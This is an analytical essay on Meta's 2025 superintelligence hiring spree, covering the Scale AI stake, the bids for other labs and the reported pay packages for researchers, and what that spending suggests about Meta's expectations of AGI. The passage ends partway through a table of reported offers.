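# Meta's 2025 superintelligence hiring spree and what it shows about the company's expectations of AGI

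## Meta before the hiring, and how pay can show what a company believes

In the summer of 2025 Meta Platforms, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, set out to hire a new team of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, largely from its competitors. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. It also made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and elsewhere. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) collects press reports of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years, though Meta disputed much of the reporting on pay. On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division for all of the company's AI work.

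These payments might show more clearly than Meta's announcements how soon its leaders expected AI that surpasses people, and how much they thought a company would gain by having it or lose by lacking it. The payments might also show how Meta stood against its competitors. But beliefs and competitive position are hard to separate, because a company that has fallen behind may pay more than a leading company with the same beliefs, since researchers need more persuading to join it.

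### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, and some executives decline to define it. When Zuckerberg first announced that he wanted to build AGI, in January 2024, he told The Verge that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". The Zimbabwe Independent also ran the interview, as *Mark Zuckerberg’s new goal is creating artificial general intelligence*. He cared about breadth, meaning that one system could do many kinds of thinking.

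Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Meta has used the word for its goal since June 2025, and the following month Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fortune (2025), in its report on that promise, called the term vague. The criticism is fair because a system could surpass people slightly or greatly, and a company that promises superintelligence commits itself to little until it explains how anyone would recognise it.

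Timelines are estimates of how soon either kind of AI will exist. The stakes are what a company expects to gain by having superintelligence or lose by lacking it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so a model can drop off the frontier when competitors release better ones. Compute means the chips and chip time that a company uses to train and run its models.

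### Why look at the money

Executives have reasons to talk about AGI whether or not they expect it. In the interview with The Verge, Zuckerberg said that many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems, so Meta needed to convey that it was building general intelligence. A statement that helps with recruiting is worth making even if the speaker privately thinks AGI is forty years off, so it is weak evidence of what they believe.

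Spending is better evidence of a company's beliefs than talk, because the company loses money if it is wrong. Similarly, someone who predicts that house prices will double probably means it if they have borrowed heavily to buy a second house. But how much a loss matters depends on how much money the company has. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that a company sends its shareholders before the annual meeting, gives its operating income for 2025 as $83.28 billion. The Scale AI purchase comes to about 17% of that, which is a serious sum even for Meta. A pay package of $300 million over four years would change a researcher's life, but it comes to $75 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Meta's annual operating income, or about eight hours' worth.

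Even a payment large enough to hurt a company can follow from quite different beliefs. Spending on a team makes sense if the value of success, multiplied by the increase in the company's chance of achieving it, exceeds the cost. A $1 billion team breaks even if it adds one percentage point to the chance of winning $100 billion, or ten points to the chance of winning $10 billion, so the amount spent doesn't by itself show how large a prize the company expects.

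The size of a pay offer is even weaker evidence of when a company expects superintelligence. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, $100 billion is worth about $75 billion today if it arrives in three years and about $39 billion if it arrives in ten. The seven-year delay roughly halves the value, whereas two people's estimates of the eventual gain can easily differ tenfold. Other things equal, a large payment is therefore better evidence of high stakes than of short timelines. Hurry is better evidence about timing, as is a willingness to give up projects that would only bring returns later. A company may also have motives unrelated to superintelligence, such as improving its advertising or keeping a researcher away from a competitor.

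The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence should change an observer's belief in a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that, before hearing about the offers, an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that Meta's leadership expects superintelligence within a few years. The odds are then 40 to 60. Suppose also that leaders with that expectation would have a 60% chance of making such offers, and leaders without it a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. Multiplying the first number in the odds by 1.5 gives 60 to 60, which raises the observer's estimate to 50%.

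If the two probabilities were instead 80% and 20%, the ratio would be 4, the odds would become 160 to 60, and the observer would end at about 73%. The offers are the same in both cases, but the guess about how a company without the belief would behave has changed. People tend to overlook that guess when a pay figure astonishes them. If a very rich company with a failed product and no special views about superintelligence would have made the same offers anyway, the ratio is close to 1 and the offers should hardly change anyone's estimate.

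### Whose beliefs the spending reflects

At most large companies, a purchase of several billion dollars reflects some compromise among executives, directors and shareholders, who may disagree about AI, but at Meta, Zuckerberg can settle the matter alone. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. As of 1 April 2026, according to Meta's proxy statement, he held 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of the total voting power, enough to carry or defeat any ordinary shareholder vote by himself. His share was almost the same during the hiring, since a shareholder proposal in the statement cites the April 2025 edition and gives 61%.

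Other shareholders have tried to change this. For the 2026 annual meeting, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, proposed that Meta move to one vote per share. Among other complaints, it cited a fall in October 2025 that took $214 billion off Meta's market value, which it attributed to investors' alarm over AI spending. The directors opposed the proposal, arguing that the two-class structure lets them and the managers focus on the long term. The proposal received 26.5% of the vote, according to CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

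So the spending of 2025 is evidence about Zuckerberg's beliefs, and much weaker evidence about what Meta's directors thought or what the stock market expected. Even for his beliefs, it is somewhat weaker evidence than the headline sums suggest, because other shareholders bore most of the cost. The same shareholder proposals put his economic interest in Meta at 13% to 14%, so his share of the $14.3 billion that went into Scale AI was roughly $1.9 billion. But he takes a salary of one dollar and no bonus, and his fortune, which Lutz put at $256 billion in July 2025, depends on his Meta shares, so a large mistake would still hurt him financially.

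### From "technobabble" to a company goal

For most of its first decade in AI research, Meta did not aim at AGI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun founded its research laboratory, FAIR, and remained the company's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Kahn (2024) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* that LeCun thought AGI might be possible eventually but was a long way off. The product teams wanted tools for particular jobs, such as tagging friends in photographs, recommending posts and finding fake accounts. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until the summer of 2022, dismissed AGI as "technobabble" that distracted people from concrete problems.

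Zuckerberg reversed this on 18 January 2024. In a video on Instagram he said that the next generation of Meta's services "requires building full general intelligence", and he moved FAIR closer to GenAI, the group that had been building AI products since 2023. Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on ‘general intelligence’ AI* (2024) reported the next day on a written post in which he said Meta would responsibly release the result as open source and make it widely available. He also said that by the end of 2024 Meta would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100s, then the industry's preferred chip for training AI, and total computing power equal to about 600,000 H100s, including its other chips. Outside analysts estimated that Meta had received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and at least three times as many as any other buyer.

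Zuckerberg gave no date for AGI. Kahn read the announcement as largely an appeal to researchers, many of whom were choosing OpenAI or well-funded startups. He thought Zuckerberg mentioned the chips to attract them too, since chips were scarce and researchers needed them for their work. Zuckerberg's explanation to The Verge supports that reading.

The chips were expensive, but they had uses other than building AGI. Meta's income comes from advertising, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements also run on AI chips. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, Meta was still telling investors that most of its capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips) supported the core business. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an analysis by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, called this approach "AI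 Incrementalism", the use of AI to improve products that already make money. A company with no particular expectation of AGI would have had good reason to buy many of the same chips. Whatever Zuckerberg was saying in public, Meta's spending up to the spring of 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that the company expected AGI, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

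Meta's main language models are called Llama. Unlike OpenAI, Meta published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and adapt them. Such models are called open-weight or, more loosely, open source. Llama 2, the version current in January 2024, was popular with developers but, as Kahn noted, not quite as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta took the lead among open models with Llama 3, then lost it to the Chinese company DeepSeek. They regard that loss as Meta's real wake-up call, though they made this judgement in July 2025, when they already knew how Llama 4 had turned out.

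Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth. The programmer Simon Willison's website (2025) reproduces both Meta's launch claims and the objection that soon followed. Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, and that Scout could take in more than ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It also claimed a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick.

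LMArena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The experimental Maverick reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one for download. On 8 April LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that its reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) observed that the experimental model's answers in these were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

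Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied manipulating the scores. heise online's headline, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, was harsher than the article's findings. The article noted that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not warn that the score belonged to a different version from the one it was giving away.

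The more damaging result came a few days later, when LMArena ranked the ordinary Maverick. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A user's post from 11 April put it in 32nd place. Visitors' votes are a crude measure that rewards style as well as substance, but the drop from second place shows how much the tuning had raised the first score. The Decoder also cast doubt on the headline claim for Scout, finding that the Llama 4 models struggled with long texts.

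LeCun went further than LMArena in January 2026, as he was leaving to start his own company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also gives his account of the aftermath, in which Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. This calls for some caution, because LeCun was leaving with grievances and his own laboratory was separate from GenAI. If he was right, Zuckerberg had a reason to look for a new team in the spring of 2025 that was unrelated to when superintelligence would arrive.

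### The delay of Behemoth

Behemoth, Meta's largest model, was supposed to put the company back at the frontier. In Meta's own tests, an early version outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several measures, including mathematics and coding. It fell behind three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Meta's competitors had moved on to such models, and Meta had nothing comparable on the market.

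On 15 May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release of Behemoth, first planned for April and then for June, to "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to improve enough on earlier models to justify a release, and senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta declined to comment. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) noted that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The Journal added that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus were also late, and investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025) repeated the comparison. A late model is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is in trouble. But Meta's delay came a month after a poor launch, and the company had no stronger model on sale in the meantime.

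Patel and colleagues gave the most detailed explanation of what went wrong, based on what they believed had happened inside Meta. They thought one problem was attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. In standard attention, each token can draw on all earlier tokens, and the computation grows with the square of the text's length. To save memory, Behemoth's designers cut the text into fixed blocks. In all but a few layers, a token could draw only on its own block, so the first token of each block had no earlier tokens to use. This is a serious handicap for a reasoning model, because a chain of steps may run longer than one block, and the later steps then lose access to the earlier ones.

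A second design choice concerned how tokens are matched with experts, the sub-networks into which engineers divide a large model so that each token passes through only a few of them. Usually a router picks the experts for each token. Meta began with the reverse, in which each expert picks the tokens it will process. That spreads the work evenly during training, when the experts might choose among 128,000 tokens at once. But a finished model generates its answer one token at a time, which leaves its experts very little to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run. Patel and colleagues think the resulting model was meaningfully worse than one trained the usual way from the start.

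The team also switched data midway through the run, from public collections of web pages to pages from Meta's own crawler, and had trouble cleaning the new data and removing duplicates. The analysts blamed all this on poor management. Research groups wanted different things, nobody in charge decided between them, and some design choices went into the model without being tested separately in small trial runs. Meta also lacked the tests that could have exposed the attention problem early. If this account is right, more chips would not have fixed Behemoth's problems, and Meta needed people who had done such a run before and whose decisions the others would accept.

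By May 2025, 11 of the 14 researchers behind the original Llama model had left Meta, according to investingLive's summary of the Journal's report. Most of the group that built Meta's reputation in language models therefore had no part in repairing Behemoth. The figure does not show how many went to competitors.

### Meta's position in May 2025

Meta could easily afford the hiring. Its revenue for 2025 would reach $201 billion, with an operating margin of 41%. It planned capital expenditure of about $72 billion that year, five times what it would soon pay for its share of Scale AI. According to Fortune, most of that expenditure was for AI projects.

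Meta forecast that it would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and unlike Microsoft and Google it did not have to share its chips with cloud customers. Yet Patel and colleagues named compute and talent as Meta's two core shortcomings. Both descriptions can be true, because Meta may have used most of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Zuckerberg could give more of them to frontier training whenever he chose.

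Meta lacked the researchers Zuckerberg needed, so he could not get them by reassigning staff. Its best released model trailed products that competitors had been selling for months, its unreleased model trailed their reasoning models, and most of the researchers who created Llama had left. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by mid-May Meta's leadership was considering a shake-up of the AI product group.

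## June 2025: the Scale AI investment and the attempts to buy other laboratories

Within weeks of the Llama 4 launch, Zuckerberg turned to Alexandr Wang, whose company worked for Meta and for several of its competitors.

### What Scale AI sold

Wang left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at 19 and founded Scale AI with Lucy Guo in 2016. Exame (2026) reports that the company grew by supplying data to makers of self-driving cars, large technology companies and governments. Much of this was labelled data, which is raw material with the answers a model should learn added by people. A worker might outline the pedestrians in a street photograph or write a good answer to a chemistry question. Scale also sold evaluations, in which people judge a model's answers to help its developer find weak points.

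Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) named Google and OpenAI among Scale's customers, and Built In's *Meta Investment Puts AI Company Scale’s Valuation at $29B* added Microsoft and the US Army. Meta had also been a customer since 2019, so it could have kept buying Scale's data without buying a stake in the company.

### The call, the memo and the price

In April 2025 Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg asked him on WhatsApp whether he had time for a call. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, retells the story from an October 2026 podcast with both men. Zuckerberg remembered the call as lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was "talent density", the idea that a laboratory needs few people as long as they are exceptional. The second was a willingness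 to start from scratch.

Zuckerberg said on the podcast that he was unhappy with the direction of Llama 4 and prepared to rebuild the team. He wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. This explains why he chose Wang even though, as Exame pointed out, Wang had never led the training of a frontier model. Wang could at best supply the leadership that Patel and colleagues thought Behemoth had lacked, and he would have to recruit people who had that experience.

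The two men told this story while promoting a new model, and people tend to remember their decisions as clearer than they were. But Fortune had already reported in June 2025 that the two began spending more time together that April.

Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), a Chinese version of Wang's interview with the podcaster David Senra, says that Zuckerberg drove the negotiations over the Scale AI investment and that they took five or six weeks. Six weeks before the announcement on 12 June was 1 May, so the first call probably came in late April, or Wang was counting to an agreement reached some days before the announcement.

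Wang also told Senra that before the deal he had argued that Meta could be one of the big winners from AGI. He reasoned that AGI would take over the chores people have to do and leave them more time for what they want to do, such as seeing friends and pursuing hobbies, which Meta's apps already served. His argument was about what Meta in particular stood to gain if AGI arrived, and it included no date.

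The Information reported that Zuckerberg was at first willing to invest $5 billion and that Wang countered with $20 billion. They settled on $14.3 billion. If the report is right, Zuckerberg nearly tripled his figure within weeks, though the two opening figures may have referred to different shares of the company. He might have gone higher, so the final price is only a lower limit on what the deal was worth to him.

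### The terms

Meta received 49% of Scale in non-voting shares, at a price that valued the company at more than $29 billion. Axios' sources put the payment at around $15 billion in cash, while Scale's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2025) gave $14.35 billion. The lawyers said Scale would distribute the money to its shareholders, including employees with vested shares. Bort (2025), in *New details emerge on Meta’s $14.3B deal for Scale*, called the arrangement "certainly unusual" because the recipients would also remain shareholders. Built In wrote that some of the money would also pay for product development, but the companies did not publish the split.

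Wang joined Meta with a small group of other Scale employees (Fortune, 2025). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became its interim chief executive, but Wang kept his seat on the board, so the head of Meta's AI work was also a director of a company that supplied Meta's competitors. Meta (2025) nevertheless stated in its report for the quarter ending in June that it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. This was an accounting judgement about Meta's rights as an investor, and it would not have reassured customers worried about what Wang might learn at board meetings.

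### Why Meta bought less than half

When Meta made the investment, it was awaiting judgment in a US antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, observed that a minority stake could avoid the scrutiny that a full purchase would have invited. The press also reported at the time that Meta kept its role in Scale small for this reason.

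American law generally requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before a very large purchase of voting shares and to wait while the authorities review it. Purchases of non-voting shares are exempt, although the authorities can still investigate them. The structure of the Scale deal closely fits this exemption, but we can only infer that Meta chose it to avoid the review.

In 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection without buying the company, and Amazon did the same with Adept and Google with Character.AI. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* likens the Scale deal to these. Meta also had a commercial reason not to buy Scale outright, because Google and OpenAI were more likely to remain customers if Scale stayed independent. Their business was part of what Meta was paying for.

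The structure also saved time. A full purchase could have been under review for months, whereas Wang joined Meta within weeks. Meta gave up voting rights in Scale despite owning almost half of it, which suggests that it cared more about getting Wang quickly than about controlling the company.

### What the $14.3 billion bought

Nusca (2025) called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", a term for buying a company to employ its staff. Verdict cites Reuters' sources, who also said the main aim was to secure Wang. A year later, Ubiratã Online's *Meta hired Alexandr Wang to build AI* still said Meta had spent over $14 billion to bring in Wang and a group of his engineers.

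These descriptions may be right about the motive, but they are misleading about the cost of the people, which is the price Meta paid minus the value of the stake it received. If ten people moved from Scale to Meta, dividing $14.3 billion by ten would give $1.43 billion each, which would make even the largest reported pay packages look small. But that calculation leaves out the 49% stake that Meta received and still owns in a company with products and paying customers.

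Meta's report for June 2025 records $13.79 billion of the payment as an investment in Scale, which leaves about half a billion dollars for everything else. The $13.79 billion overstates the value of the shares, because the accounts start from what Meta paid rather than from an independent appraisal.

A rough alternative is to compare the price with Scale's 2024 valuation, which *Meta Befriends Scale AI* gives as $13.8 billion. At that valuation, a 49% stake was worth about $6.8 billion, so Meta paid a premium of about $7.5 billion. The true premium was smaller if Scale's business had grown since 2024, or larger if Wang's departure damaged it. The $7.5 billion is about 9% of Meta's 2025 operating income, compared with 17% for the full price. That is still a very large sum for one executive and a small group of colleagues, and it excludes their pay at Meta.

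Most of the cash went to investors and employees who did not join Meta, but Wang must have received a good deal too. Exame notes that he became a billionaire in 2021, when investors valued Scale at $7.3 billion, which implies that he owned about 14% of it. A similar share of the 2025 payout would have come to around $2 billion. This money paid for shares he already owned and was not a salary, but it probably made him easier to recruit.

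Data explains less of the price. The companies said that the deal would substantially expand their commercial relationship, and *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reported that Meta would get priority access to Scale's data operations. Droege denied this on 1 July, saying of Meta in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that "there's no preferential access that they have to anything". He needed to reassure other customers, so his denial is not conclusive. But even if Meta did get priority, it could have signed a large supply contract for far less than $14.3 billion.

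Meta could in principle resell the stake, but a buyer for a large block of non-voting shares in a private company would be hard to find, and Meta would probably have to accept a discount. The purchase therefore looks like several billion dollars spent to hire Wang quickly, with the rest of the money in an investment that may not hold its value.

### Scale after the deal

The investment soon damaged Scale's business. A developer's orders for training data reveal what it is trying to teach its next model, so Google and OpenAI had good reason not to send those orders to a company that Meta half owned. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. In a public letter that June, Droege tried to "correct some misunderstandings" about the deal and promised that Scale's work would accelerate.

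In July Scale dismissed 200 full-time employees, 14% of its staff, according to Benzinga's *Scale AI Slashes 14% Of Workforce After Meta's $14 Billion Investment*. That implies a workforce of about 1,400, nearly all of whom had stayed when Wang left. Droege told employees that the company had expanded its generative AI work too quickly and had built up unnecessary bureaucracy. Losing its largest customer probably made things worse, but overexpansion takes longer than a month, so some of the trouble probably predated Meta's investment.

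A year later, Scale was moving away from the data business Wang had built it on. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale expected its AI applications for companies and governments to overtake its data business within 18 months. That could happen because applications were growing fast or because data sales were shrinking, so the forecast does not show how well Scale was doing.

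Meta has not published a current value for its stake. Its accounting method keeps the investment at cost unless another transaction reveals a new price or Meta judges that the stake has lost value. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) gave total write-downs of $624 million on all such holdings, the same total as in December 2024, before it invested in Scale. So by the end of March 2026 it had not written down the Scale investment. Since Meta makes that judgement itself, this is only weak evidence that the shares were still worth what it paid.

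### The laboratories that would not sell

In the first half of 2025 Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI), according to CNBC. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had founded SSI a year earlier with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and he turned Meta down. Press reports say that Zuckerberg also discussed buying Perplexity, which ran an AI search engine, and Thinking Machines Lab, a new research company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Those talks failed over price and strategy.

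SSI is the most revealing of these targets. In March 2025 its investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had about 20 employees and no revenue. Buying it at that price would have cost Meta 36% of its 2025 operating income, or $1.5 billion per SSI employee. Price per employee makes some sense as a measure for SSI, though not for Scale, because SSI had little to sell besides its people and their research.

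However, approaching a laboratory about a purchase did not commit Meta to buying it, and Zuckerberg might have withdrawn once he heard the price. The amount Meta paid for Scale is better evidence of what he was willing to spend.

### Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross

After failing to buy SSI, Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, and his investment partner Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. The two men ran NFDG, a venture capital firm that invested in AI startups. In June, The Information reported that Meta was discussing hiring both men and buying the firm, and CNBC reported that Meta would take a stake in it. Gross joined in July. Friedman took charge of AI products and applied research, as Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

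Meta's accounts do not name NFDG, but some of the figures are consistent with an investment in the fund. By 30 June 2025, Meta had put $1.98 billion into unnamed entities that it did not control. The line in its accounts that includes them had stood at only $52 million at the end of 2024. After June, Meta offered up to $3.0 billion to buy further interests in the same entities from their other owners. These entities and the Scale stake account for almost all of the roughly $15.9 billion that Meta invested in private companies in the first half of 2025. If Meta had bought into NFDG by 30 June, the money is almost certainly in the line that includes these entities.

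If these entities are NFDG's funds, Meta offered to spend up to about $5 billion. As with Scale, the money bought shares, here in a portfolio of startups, some of which might become very valuable, so it would be wrong to treat the total as the price of hiring two people. The offer also probably made it easier for Friedman and Gross to leave, because fund managers have obligations to their investors, and Meta was offering to buy those investors out.

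### Urgency and weakness

Hiring researchers one at a time takes months, and they then have to learn to work together. Buying a laboratory brings in a team that already works together, along with its code and half-finished research. Paying extra for this only makes sense if the buyer has a lot to lose from delay. The attempts to buy laboratories and the speed of the Scale deal therefore suggest that Zuckerberg was in a hurry.

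Zuckerberg could have been in a hurry for two reasons. If he expected superintelligence within a few years, a laboratory that Meta assembled slowly might be ready too late. He might also have worried about ordinary competition, since OpenAI and Google were releasing better models every few months and people were getting used to asking ChatGPT their questions. The interest in Perplexity fits the second reason, because Perplexity had a popular product and did not train frontier models from scratch. The interest in SSI fits the first better, because SSI had no product and described itself as going straight for superintelligence. But someone who only wanted good language models might also have paid a great deal for Sutskever, one of the most accomplished researchers in the field. The approach to SSI is therefore only moderate evidence that Zuckerberg expected superintelligence soon.

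The attempts to buy other laboratories are stronger evidence that Zuckerberg had little confidence in Meta's own team. By the end of July, outsiders held the three leading positions he described to investors. Wang ran the division, Friedman ran its products, and Shengjia Zhao, a recruit from OpenAI, was chief scientist. Meta would have promoted at least one of its existing AI managers to these positions if it had trusted them.

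Sutskever's refusal also showed that Meta's money could not buy every laboratory it wanted. The founders of the most sought-after laboratories could raise billions from investors and stay independent, so they had little need to sell to a company whose models had fallen behind. Meta could still try to recruit their employees, and those of OpenAI and Google, one at a time, and by June Zuckerberg was already contacting them himself.

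## Summer 2025: the offers to individual researchers

### The list and the calls

Zuckerberg chose whom to approach from a list that the Wall Street Journal called "The List". According to PYMNTS's *Top AI Researchers Field Hundred-Million-Dollar Offers Amid Talent War*, which summarises a New York Times report, Meta looked for a doctorate in a related field, experience at a top laboratory and contributions to AI research. Few people had all three. In *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, Goldman (2025) cited industry insiders who thought fewer than 1,000 people in the world could build the most advanced language models.

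Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He called and messaged candidates and invited some to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Bloomberg reported that he wanted a team of about 50. Shibu (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*, adds that he rearranged the seating at Meta's offices so that the new team would be close to him. He was running a company of roughly 70,000 people at the time, so spending weeks on recruiting suggests that the project mattered a great deal to him, though it doesn't show why.

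OpenAI was Meta's main target. By the start of August, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). Some recruits moved in groups that had already changed employers together. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had left Google DeepMind to open OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, then joined Meta in June 2025. The Decoder (2025) reported in July that Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had moved together from Google to OpenAI in 2023, were also leaving for Meta. Hiring such groups gave Zuckerberg a little of what he had wanted from buying a whole laboratory.

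### The first eleven hires

In the memo of 30 June that created Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg named eleven researchers who had just joined or were about to. Seven came from OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao. Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google DeepMind, Joel Pobar from Anthropic, and Johan Schalkwyk from the voice startup Sesame AI. Fortune (2025) published the full text of the memo.

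They had experience that Meta lacked. Bansal had helped create o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Zuckerberg credited him with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which means rewarding a model during training when the steps it writes out lead to a good answer. Lin, Ren and Yu had worked on later OpenAI reasoning models, and Rae had led work on reasoning for Gemini 2.5. A company that only wanted better advertising would have had little use for most of these people, so the hires are good evidence that Zuckerberg wanted a frontier model. Like his approach to Safe Superintelligence, they are weaker evidence that he expected superintelligence soon.

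In the memo, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" but gave no date for it. He gave a timeline only for catching up, saying the new team would try "to get to the frontier in the next year or so" while other staff continued working on Llama 4.1 and 4.2.

### What was in a package

Meta offered its recruits a salary, a signing bonus and shares, with much of the value in the shares. Shares usually vest in portions over four years, and employees who leave early forfeit those that haven't vested. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, says that Meta typically tied its grants to performance, that some took longer than four years to vest, and that payouts could vary with the share price. But WIRED's sources described grants that vested immediately. The terms probably differed between recruits, so a reported total doesn't show how much of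 the money was guaranteed.

Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) pointed out that packages weighted towards stock could lose most of their value if Meta's share price dropped. If the new team failed and the share price fell with it, the promised shares would cost Meta less than the headline figure. If the team succeeded, the researchers would earn more than that figure, but Meta could easily afford it. A cash bonus would cost the same either way, so an offer of $200 million in shares shows less confidence on Zuckerberg's part than an offer of $200 million in cash.

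### The reported offers

In mid-June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, started the public argument over pay by saying on Uncapped, his brother's podcast, that Meta was offering many of his staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and more than that in pay each year. *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* (Nolan, 2025) also reports his claim that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied at a staff meeting on 26 June. *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) quotes him from a leaked recording: "the market's hot. It's not that hot."

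Later reports gave larger figures. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cites WIRED's report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. In July Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led the team behind Apple's main AI models, was joining Meta for about $200 million.

Matt Deitke was 24 when Meta tried to hire him. He had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington and had recently helped found a startup called Vercept. According to a New York Times report carried by The Star as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), Zuckerberg telephoned him and Meta offered around $125 million. Deitke declined. Zuckerberg then met him in person, Meta doubled the offer, and he accepted.

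Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, refused the largest reported offer to a named researcher but joined Meta in October 2025. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* described the terms as undisclosed.

| Recruit (previous employer) | Reported total | Years | Average per year | Source | Meta's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
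| Unnamed staff (OpenAI) | $100 million signing bonus, plus yearly pay | Not given | Over $100 million, besides the bonus | Altman, in Nolan | Bosworth called Altman "dishonest" | Unknown |
| Unnamed researchers (OpenAI and others) | Up to $300 million | 4 | Up to $75 million | WIRED, in Axios | Spokesman Andy Stone said reports misrepresented the packages | Unclear |
| Trapit Bansal (OpenAI) | No figure reported | – | – | TechCrunch, in Shibu, on the move only | – | Joined, June 2025 |
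| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai (OpenAI) | $100 million signing bonus | – | – | Several reports, in Axios | Meta declined to comment on recruits' pay; Beyer called the bonus "fake news" | Joined, June 2025 |
| Ruoming Pang (Apple) | $200 million or more | "Several" | About $50 million if over 4 years | Bloomberg, in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* | Declined to comment on recruits' pay | Joined, July 2025 |
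| Matt Deitke (Vercept), first offer | About $125 million | 4 | About $31 million | New York Times, in The Star | Declined to comment on recruits' pay | Refused |
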